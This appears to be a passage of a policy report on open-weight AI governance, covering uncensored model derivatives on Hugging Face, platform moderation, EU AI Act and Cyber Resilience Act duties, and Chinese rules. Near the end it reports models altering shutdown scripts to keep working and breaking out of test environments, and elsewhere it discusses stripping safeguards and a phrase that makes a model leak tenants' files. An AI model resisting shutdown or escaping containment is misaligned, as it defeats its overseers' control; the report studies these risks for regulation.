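Some derivatives are harmful by design. The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them in 8,164 compressed versions, an average of 2.4 per original. Production rose from about 89 originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, as the work became easier to automate.

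These repositories make up well under 1% of the more than 2 million that Xu and colleagues counted on the platform. The figures are approximate, because 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the repositories and no person checked a sample. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier study by Sokhansanj, identified 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models.

Neither count shows how many people use such models. Sokhansanj found that more than half of the repositories were packaged for consumer hardware, but full-precision and 16-bit versions, which need more memory, had the most downloads. Evidence of actual use is mostly anecdotal, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains.

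GitHub shows part of what people build. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications there that used or recommended a model without safeguards, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, a security team might want a model that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks.

Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed versions, which suggests that a platform could reduce the supply by acting against very few people. One of the three, which had published 936 compressed versions, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data. 10a Labs says copies remain elsewhere but doesn't report how many. Another account had converted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary, so closing it would mostly have hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

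### What the platforms' rules say

Hugging Face bans terrorist content, any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and the publication of private information, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks websites' terms. Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Neither list bans a model just for lacking safeguards.

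GitHub also forbids sexual depictions of minors, including AI-generated ones, and its rules on AI tools cover projects for making terrorist content or intimate images of people without their consent. It judges a project in context, looking at its configuration, marketing, documentation and links. This is a sensible way to treat tools with several uses, but two moderators could reach different decisions about the same project.

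Publishers on Hugging Face can restrict access to their models by gating them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that users often only have to agree to share their username and email address, though some publishers ask for more. GitHub has no equivalent for public repositories, which anyone can copy, and only invited people can access private ones. An email address is weak proof of identity on either site. ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China, has stricter legal duties to verify users and remove illegal content, and a later section covers the penalties for breaching them.

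Hugging Face can remove a model or close an account. A user who disagrees can contest the decision by email or through a certified out-of-court dispute body. In copyright cases, the uploader can file a counter-notice, after which the person who complained has 14 US business days to take legal action. GitHub also accepts appeals. Neither platform's process does much to help people who use a removed model, who may lose a component they depend on even though they had no part in the dispute.

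Governments have started to influence these rules. Hugging Face added the duty on uploaders after warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if the company doesn't enforce its new terms.

In letters from 2025, published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argued that it was not a "model distribution platform" under the Australian standard. It said that its file size limits made it unsuitable for sharing models and that it couldn't detect misuse of models it didn't run. The regulator replied that users could split a model into several files, and that sharing models need only be one of a service's purposes for it to count as such a platform. It added that an image model linked to child abuse material seemed to be available on GitHub in much the same form, even if the original had gone.

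Most of the duties in the letters concern things GitHub can do, such as setting terms, answering reports and acting on a model once it knows of abuse. GitHub is right, though, that it can't watch what happens on a private computer.

### Platforms as the main point of control

The regulator calls hosting platforms "gatekeepers", comparing them to app stores. Platforms are far fewer than the developers who adapt models, they can act within minutes, and most people find models through them. They can also see a model's description and the related models it lists, which the original developer may never look at. Removing a model's page or adding a prominent warning may be enough to deter a careless adapter or a casual misuser.

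Partnership on AI notes that platforms enforce their rules through user accounts, which works better against people who upload models than against those who download them. Written rules also achieve little unless someone enforces them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on Hugging Face for generating pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's own policy.

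Models removed from one platform can reappear on another. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the users re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. The ban may still have helped, because moving takes effort and may lose some of the audience. Platforms could share hashes of removed files to help block exact copies, but they would also need lineage tests to catch altered ones.

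A stricter platform would also make more mistakes. About 30% of the 17,727 repositories that 10a Labs' searches found were false positives, so a platform that had deleted every result would have removed more than 5,000 unrelated projects. Even a correctly identified model may be useful to researchers who study how safeguards fail. Hosts could restrict such models to approved researchers, but they would need staff to judge applications. Checking every model before it appears would be even slower, and Partnership on AI warns that it could turn a neutral host into a publisher.

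Another question is who gave these companies the authority to remove content. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy lets it act against content outside the listed categories without stating the criteria or promising notice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes apparently inconsistent treatment of the two leaders. A private host may have legal or commercial reasons for such a choice, but outsiders can't judge those reasons unless the host publishes them.

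A platform that acts as a gatekeeper should give reasons for each removal, report how many it makes and offer an appeal to someone outside the company. In an emergency, it could remove the content first and allow the appeal afterwards. These measures wouldn't have helped Civitai's users, however, because the pressure to remove content came from payment companies, and most users had no direct dealings with them.

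## Complying with European Union law

Most of the security practices described earlier are voluntary, but two European Union laws make some of them mandatory. The AI Act applies to AI models and systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices.

The AI Act's duties for models fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository can put it on the EU market, and the provider is the uploader, not the hosting platform. Tamarack's developer would therefore have duties even if it had no office in Europe. The guidelines aren't binding,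 since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), it left the main obligations for these models generally unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, but it probably means those the Commission published on 18 July 2025.

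A publisher should answer five questions in this order:

1. Is the model general-purpose? If not, the Act's duties for such models don't apply.
2. Does the licence qualify as free and open-source?
3. Does the publisher make money from access to the model? The open-source exemption requires a qualifying licence and no such charge.
4. Does the model pose systemic risk? If so, the exemption ends.
5. Did the publisher start from someone else's model? If so, the publisher may not count as a provider at all.

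### Is the model general-purpose?

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is fairly low. One of the Commission's examples exceeds it with only 1.7 billion parameters because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls short because it was trained on far less data.

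The test is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much computing power went into it. The duties apply only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which includes giving a model away as part of a business, so a hobbyist with no commercial purpose may fall outside the rules. A developer can also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market. If another firm then builds the model into a product for that market, that firm becomes the model's provider.

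### Does the licence qualify, and does anyone pay?

The licence must let everyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. In the European Commission's view, a licence does not meet this requirement if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get another licence. Meta's Llama licences include such a user limit.

The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This is much less than the Open Source Initiative requires, since the provider can withhold the training code. The Commission is also more tolerant of use restrictions and accepts safety terms that are proportionate to a significant risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A Responsible AI Licence with a few narrow bans might therefore qualify. It is less clear whether Z.AI's licence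 for GLM-5.3 would, because its security review for very large companies is described as a safety measure but depends on a company's revenue, not on how it uses the model.

A publisher can gate access to a model and keep the exemption if the checks are reasonable security measures and don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But a publisher who requires personal data for anything other than security is treated as charging for the model. A publisher who collects downloaders' email addresses to send them advertisements could therefore lose the exemption.

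The exemption doesn't cover a model that is free for academics but not for businesses, or one that people can reach only through the provider's own paid or advertising-funded website. A provider can sell optional support and premium versions and keep the exemption if the model itself stays free. During a staged release, a developer that offers only a paid hosted service can't yet claim the exemption, because the weights aren't public.

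### What the exemption removes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the amended text of the main provision, and the guidelines lead to the following division:

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
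| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy and the data summary are still required because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from having their work mined for data. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

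The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to give. That reasoning doesn't extend to systemic risk, so the Act treats open and closed models alike once they pose it. People can inspect Tamarack's weights, but this doesn't show that anyone tested whether the model helps attackers, and it doesn't stop attackers from using it.

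A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, such as complete chatbots, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's transparency rules or do something the Act prohibits. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the omnibus added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans also apply to systems released under an open licence.

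### Does the model pose systemic risk?

A model poses systemic risk in the Act's sense if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. For a large language model that uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission gives this approximation:

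operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission's formula uses total parameters because it is meant for models that use all of them. But the Commission's general method counts the operations a model performs, so the number of active parameters gives a better estimate for models that activate only some.

Suppose Tamarack has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the presumption's threshold of 10²⁵. The model would reach the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, and training on 60 trillion would take 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. Using the total parameter count by mistake would make each estimate of operations ten times too high.

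The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and the first version of Tamarack would stay below the threshold even if its true figure were 30% higher. But the developer must also count the operations used for later training and for generating any private synthetic data, including examples it discarded. The Commission considers further training by the same company to be part of the same model's development, so the developer must add up the operations across versions. For example, Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so it would have to count both stages.

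The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and this argument might be plausible for an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by several months. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification, and the duties apply while it considers the developer's argument.

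### What the compute test misses

If researchers found a way to train equally capable models with half the computing power, a developer could match the 60-trillion-token Tamarack with 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations and avoid the presumption, even though the new model could do just as much harm.

Distillation has a similar effect, because a company doesn't have to count the operations used to train the model it imitates. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) warns that rigid thresholds can miss efficient, dangerous models and catch inefficient, harmless ones, and recommends adjusting the thresholds based on evaluation results.

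The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". Under the Act, a model with the most advanced capabilities poses systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. But the Commission lists only its compute thresholds as triggers for notification, so it would have to discover such a model itself or hear about it from the Act's scientific panel. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk, but once the weights are public, it is too late to require tests before release.

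The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. That order seems wrong, since raising the threshold would exempt weaker models but wouldn't cover efficient, capable ones.

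Outsiders also struggle to check a developer's calculation of training compute. They can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but they can't count the tokens used to train it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from several civil society groups urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of computing power.

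### Has someone else's model changed enough?

A firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

| What the adapter knows about the original | Operations above which the adapter becomes a provider |
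|---|---|
| Training took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Training took 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Training figure unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Training figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

If the tenancy-law firm fine-tunes the smaller version of Tamarack on 100 million tokens, it uses about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is a hundred-thousandth of the amount that would make the firm a provider. It would have to train on 10 trillion tokens to reach that amount.

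The limit is much lower if the firm neither knows nor can estimate how many operations were used to train the original model. The firm could then become a provider after fine-tuning Tamarack on about 140 billion tokens. Upstream developers could prevent this by publishing the number of operations, even when the exemption frees them from writing full documentation.

Anyone who becomes a provider by adapting a model only has to document their own changes and new data, and cover that data in their copyright policy and summary. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the adapted model does too, and the new provider takes on the heavier duties for it.

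The one-third rule separates ordinary fine-tuning from the creation of a nearly new model fairly well, but it works badly for safety because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. Someone who publishes an "uncensored" Tamarack has greatly changed its risk but falls far below the limit. The Commission could still rely on the underlying test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points to the same wording. But a publisher who reads only the number will probably conclude that the rules don't apply.

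Several modest changes in a row could also escape the limit. If five firms each add training worth 30% of Tamarack's original total, no single firm passes the limit, but together they add 150% of the original total.

### The Code of Practice and models nobody can recall

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that don't follow the Code must show compliance in another way, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information.

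The safety chapter requires a company to set out in advance how it will assess and reduce serious risks, to test the model, and to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must also say who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company has to divide the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

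De Gregorio argues that such rules assume a degree of control that developers give up when they publish weights. For example, monitoring misses people who run the model privately, and protecting unreleased weights from theft does nothing once they are published. De Gregorio wrote in May 2025 about the Code's third draft, and the final version partly answers the criticism. It ends the duty to protect weights from theft when the developer publishes them. It also requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, and its examples include fine-tuning attacks. In practice, this requires worst-case testing. Some of the monitoring it suggests, such as watching software repositories and public forums, also works for downloaded models.

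One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, states that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release, which makes early notification especially important. Early notification is right but insufficient, because the Act also requires providers to keep assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout a model's life, and they can do little to reduce it once the weights are public.

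De Gregorio would control specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models, for example by keeping the core weights open and restricting components for offensive hacking. This would preserve more of the benefits of openness, though De Gregorio admits it is technically difficult. Moonshot's experience suggests why, since removing security data from K3.1 Pro's training reduced its hacking skill only slightly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests that the AI Office's network of model evaluators develop standards specifically for open-weight releases. This would fill a gap, because the Code doesn't state the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

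### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release, which matters most for open weights.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. A firm that builds on an open model could use the channel for downstream providers to report missing information. Mätzler's company represents model providers in the EU, so it sees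 the requests firsthand but also earns money from helping companies comply.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the Act's strongest measure. It would work against a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could only stop the provider from offering the files.

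The office's resources are also limited. Its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, and the open letter was urging it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the rules don't yet fully cover many older open-weight models that people still download.

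### When a shared model counts as a product

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies only if someone supplies the product commercially. Whether the Act covers a shared model depends on the model's form and on who earns money from it.

| What someone shares | Likely position under the Cyber Resilience Act |
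|---|---|
| A file of weights alone | Uncertain, because the Act defines software as computer code |
| A chatbot program that includes the weights, for sale | A product, and the seller is its manufacturer |
| The same program for free, with paid support that makes a profit | Probably a product |
| The same program for free, with no attempt to make money | Not covered |
| A correction that a volunteer sends to someone else's project | The volunteer has no duties |
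| A page on a hosting platform | Hosting alone doesn't make the platform a supplier |

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act have different tests for payment. A company that gives away a model and sells optional support can keep its exemption under the AI Act, but if the support makes a profit, the company may still be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The tenancy-law firm's position also differs from that of Tamarack's developer. The firm has almost no duties for the model under the AI Act, but if it sells the model together with its look-up program, it is the manufacturer of the whole product, including parts that other people wrote.

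A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm. It counts software, including AI, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Open-source stewards and the reporting duty

Many companies build products from open-source software that a foundation maintains but doesn't sell. The Cyber Resilience Act calls such a foundation an open-source software steward. A steward must be an organisation, not an individual, and must give sustained support to particular open-source programs intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation would probably qualify for PyTorch. An organisation that only publishes weights is a less certain case, for the same reason that the weights themselves are.

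A steward has to write and follow a cybersecurity policy, encourage people to report vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities when they ask. It must also report attacks to the extent that it helps develop the software or runs the systems used for development. It doesn't have to certify the software or promise years of updates, as a manufacturer does, and the authorities can't fine it.

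Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They report to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform:

- within 24 hours of learning of the problem, an early warning;
- within 72 hours, a fuller notification;
- a final report, within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

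These duties also cover products already on sale. It is less clear whether stewards must report yet, because their duty is in an article that takes effect with most of the Act on 11 December 2027 but refers to reporting rules already in force. A cautious foundation would prepare to report now.

If attackers were attacking the tenancy-law firm's product with the phrase that makes Tamarack reveal tenants' files, the firm would have 24 hours to send a warning. It couldn't wait for Tamarack's developer to finish a fix. If a researcher had found the phrase but no attackers were using it, the duty wouldn't apply, so the developer could keep the finding private while preparing the fix.

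### Can volunteers bear the duties?

In a 2023 open letter, the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned that the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act would discourage people from sharing software. Volunteers can't pay lawyers, and they have no contract with the companies that use their work. The final law largely met this objection by creating the steward category and exempting non-commercial developers. It also requires manufacturers to check the open-source components they use, report any flaws to the maintainers and share fixes they have written. If companies comply, maintainers should receive more reports of flaws and more help fixing them.

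Developers have a similar complaint about the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider, and that even major modifications require developers to document only the changes. The Commission's guidelines also give transactions between microenterprises as an example of what doesn't count as making money from a model.

This answer is convincing for a volunteer who adapts a model at home, but less so for a small research group that trains one from scratch. Under the Commission's hardware assumptions, reaching 10²³ operations takes about 56,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost roughly $110,000 at $2 an hour. Few hobbyists spend that much, but a university group or an online collective might get the computing time as a donation. Such a group would still need a copyright policy and a data summary if its release counted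 as commercial activity.

A collective also has to work out who is legally responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is usually the collective's coordinator, so one unpaid organiser could be responsible for data that dozens of people collected. The collective should set up a legal entity before training starts and record each data source as members add it, because reconstructing the list afterwards is much harder.

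## Complying with Chinese rules for open-source AI

Chinese rules depend much more than European ones on whether someone offers a service to the public. A company in China can publish a model's weights with few duties specific to AI, but it may need to pass a security assessment before it opens a chatbot that runs on them. European law places duties on whoever puts a model on the market and relaxes them if the release is open enough.

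China has no general AI law. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing legislation and reports that one such revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers. The rules that matter for open-source AI are therefore scattered and differ in legal force.

### Which rules bind

China Policy divides the system into three layers, with enforcement campaigns that cut across them.

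| Part of the system | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | Public-facing generative AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Binding |
| National standards | Licence structure and, in a draft, platforms that host open models | Voluntary |
| Sector rules | Open-source software in finance, with other sectors expected to follow | Mandatory, according to China Policy |
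| Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns | Online content and now open-source communities | Regulators can penalise hosts |

The first layer of rules comes from interim measures that took effect in August 2023. Before launch, the provider of a covered service must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its app must then display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2025, providers had filed 748 services, 446 of them that year. Another 435 applications had completed registration, a simpler procedure for products that call an already filed model.

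So far, the sector rules are three standards for open-source software in finance, which the People's Bank of China issued in January 2024. They cover terminology, management and evaluation. A bank should check each standard's code before treating it as compulsory, because "/T" in the code of a Chinese standard means it is recommended, as with the licence standard GB/T 44272-2024.

The CAC began the Qinglang campaigns to clean up online content. Hosts of open-source projects now risk penalties if they fail to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic datasets and models. Because "problematic" is vague and hosts may be punished for leaving a model up, they have good reason to remove too much.

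### Publishing weights and offering a service

Suppose Tamarack's developer is a company in Hangzhou that only uploads the weights to ModelScope. The interim measures exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the company doesn't have to file. It still has to obey general laws on copyright, personal data and exports, and ModelScope has to know the company's identity.

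The company's position changes if it also opens a chatbot:

| Matter | Weights only | Public service in China |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | Not required | Required if the service can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Agreement with users | A licence is enough | A service agreement must set out both sides' rights and duties |
| Training data | General law applies | The provider must also use lawfully sourced data and base models |
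| Security incidents | No means of seeing what happens on private machines | The provider must prepare for data breaches and report them within 24 hours |
| Responsibility for output | Less likely | More likely, especially if the provider adapts the model and profits from it |

The duties on agreements, data and breaches come from Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, which also describes a court case on responsibility for output. Users of a platform that offered small add-on models for generating images had made pictures of the fictional character Ultraman that closely resembled licensed ones. In February 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because it had served users directly, modified an open-source model for particular purposes and earned money from the results.

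This reasoning protects developers who only publish weights better than it protects organisations that build services on them. If a housing charity in Hangzhou ran its own fine-tuned version of Tamarack as a public chatbot, the charity would have to deal with the regulator, even though the developer knows far more about the model. A free demonstration on the model's page could also count as a service if the Chinese public can use it, so publishing the files without one is safer for a developer who wants to avoid filing.

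### Open-source risks in Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary and is the most detailed official account of AI risks. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of open-source models: people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can update or repair every copy. The same passage also criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them.

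A developer can use the list of risks to decide what to disclose. For an open model, that would include how easily testers removed the safeguards and how users will learn of a corrected version. TC260 also lists as risks the failure to keep a record of training data and the failure to take effective steps to ensure that the sources are lawful, so a developer should be able to produce a record of its training data.

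The framework specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models, according to an interview from the state broadcaster CCTV in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This puts some responsibility on downstream users. Guidance carries no penalties by itself, but developers could copy the prohibitions into their licences, and platforms into their terms.

CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that, under the framework, companies should build security into design, development, launch, operation and retirement, and should be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. A company with a hosted service can do all of this, but the developer of an open-weight model can only stop supporting it, not retire the copies others have downloaded. TC260 itself describes this weakness.

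TC260 separates component risks from supply-chain risks. Component risks are flaws or backdoors in frameworks, code libraries, protocols and plug-ins. The only supply-chain risk TC260 describes is that "individual countries" may use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software, tools and services. Reducing one type of risk can increase the other. For example, a developer who replaces a heavily tested foreign library with a new domestic one is less exposed to sanctions, but fewer people will have checked the new library for flaws.

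Tests for some of these risks are also missing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China urgently needs routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Until such tests exist, developers who follow the framework in good faith could still produce evidence of very different quality.

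### What changed from version 2.0

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, was more like a "declaration" of goals and principles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

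Version 2.0 mainly warned that a flaw in an open base model could spread to everything people built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its only proposed remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Better assessment would do little to stop a criminal who already has the weights. Elsewhere, version 2.0 included a more useful measure, calling for developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training.

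Version 3.0 explains more precisely why open models are hard to govern, which is that their safeguards can be removed and there is no universal way to repair them. It also reflects a year in which AI agents became much more capable. It describes reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that broke out of test environments and into real systems.

### How regulators can use voluntary guidance

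Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in the CCTV interview that the framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a standard for assessing companies. He added that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers.

The filing system provides a precedent. The 2023 measures required a security assessment, and in February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on what the assessment should cover, including training data, the model and safety measures. Jia explains in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that the document wasn't mandatory but became an important reference for authorities judging a service. A provider that ignored it would have needed another way to persuade the regulator that its service was safe.

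Guidance can also become a formal standard quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary one from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster.

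A company should therefore treat version 3.0 as advance notice. It would be sensible to keep a short record of which recommendations it followed, which it didn't and why. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system of self-assessments by companies, outside verification and spot checks by regulators, and this record would help with all three.

Developers can't know in advance how strictly officials will apply a flexible standard. A large company can ask the regulator or hire one of its former employees, but a start-up may do more than the standard requires or decide not to launch.

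### The platform standard and the OpenAtom Foundation

A draft national standard on technical requirements for open-source model platforms is under review. Its drafters include the China Electronics Standardisation Institute (CESI), the OpenAtom Foundation, Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The standard is voluntary, but regulators running the Qinglang campaigns already penalise hosts for poor identity checks and slow removals, so a platform could comply with the standard to show that its procedures are adequate.

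Alibaba, one of the drafters, runs ModelScope and knows what a platform can realistically check. But it would also benefit from requirements that ModelScope already meets and a smaller rival would find expensive. Reviewers should ask what each requirement would cost a university or volunteer group that hosts a few hundred models.

OpenAtom is a non-profit foundation set up in June 2020 with backing from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its founders include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It has no power to regulate, but it incubates open-source projects, governs their communities and sits on the national committees that write standards for them.

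OpenAtom's influence comes largely from procurement. Most Chinese open-source projects are each run by a single company, and public buyers worry about depending on a supplier that could change a project to suit itself. When a company moves a project to OpenAtom, buyers can see it as shared infrastructure with known rules. CESI can then write standards around the project, and state-owned enterprises can more easily buy products based on it. China Policy describes this as turning open source "from a community practice into procurement infrastructure".

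A small project can use the arrangement to reach large customers, but only if it can do the paperwork. OpenAtom's independence is also limited. Its chair since March 2026, Xie Shaofeng, spent two decades at the ministry, and its founders include the companies whose dominance worries the buyers. Buyers have reason to check who can approve changes to a project's code as well as whose name is on it.

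### Less dependence on foreign code and hosts

The Chinese government also wants to rely less on technology that another country could cut off. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and falls under American law, so a sanctions order could stop Chinese developers from receiving updates overnight. Chinese developers also still use PyTorch and TensorFlow far more than the domestic frameworks. China Policy's figures show an even wider gap in hosting:

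| Field | Foreign | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting, number of users | GitHub, about 150 million | Gitee, about 14 million |
| Model hosting, number of models | Hugging Face, over 2 million | ModelScope, about 170,000 |

The hosting figures understate the Chinese platforms' importance within China, because GitHub and Hugging Face serve the whole world. But they show that neither Gitee nor ModelScope could replace its foreign counterpart without a serious loss of material. The domestic sites are mainly a backup in case developers lose access to the foreign ones. Officials encourage developers to keep using the foreign sites, both to obtain material and to gain influence by contributing.

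Substitution has gone further in operating systems. openEuler, a Linux-based system backed by Huawei and OpenAtom, accounted for 57.3% of new server installations in China in 2025, up from 50.2% a year earlier. Chinese firms still use Kubernetes, Google's software for managing large cloud systems, but have built their own tools and support services around it. Kubernetes holds about 70% of the Chinese market. If the firms lost access to updates, they could keep running the version they have.

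That fallback lets users keep the program, but it doesn't provide future security fixes. Chinese engineers would have to find and repair flaws in a frozen version themselves, without help from most of the people who know the code. Taking part in foreign projects is therefore also a security measure, because it trains the people who would have to take over.

### Chinese arguments for openness and lighter rules

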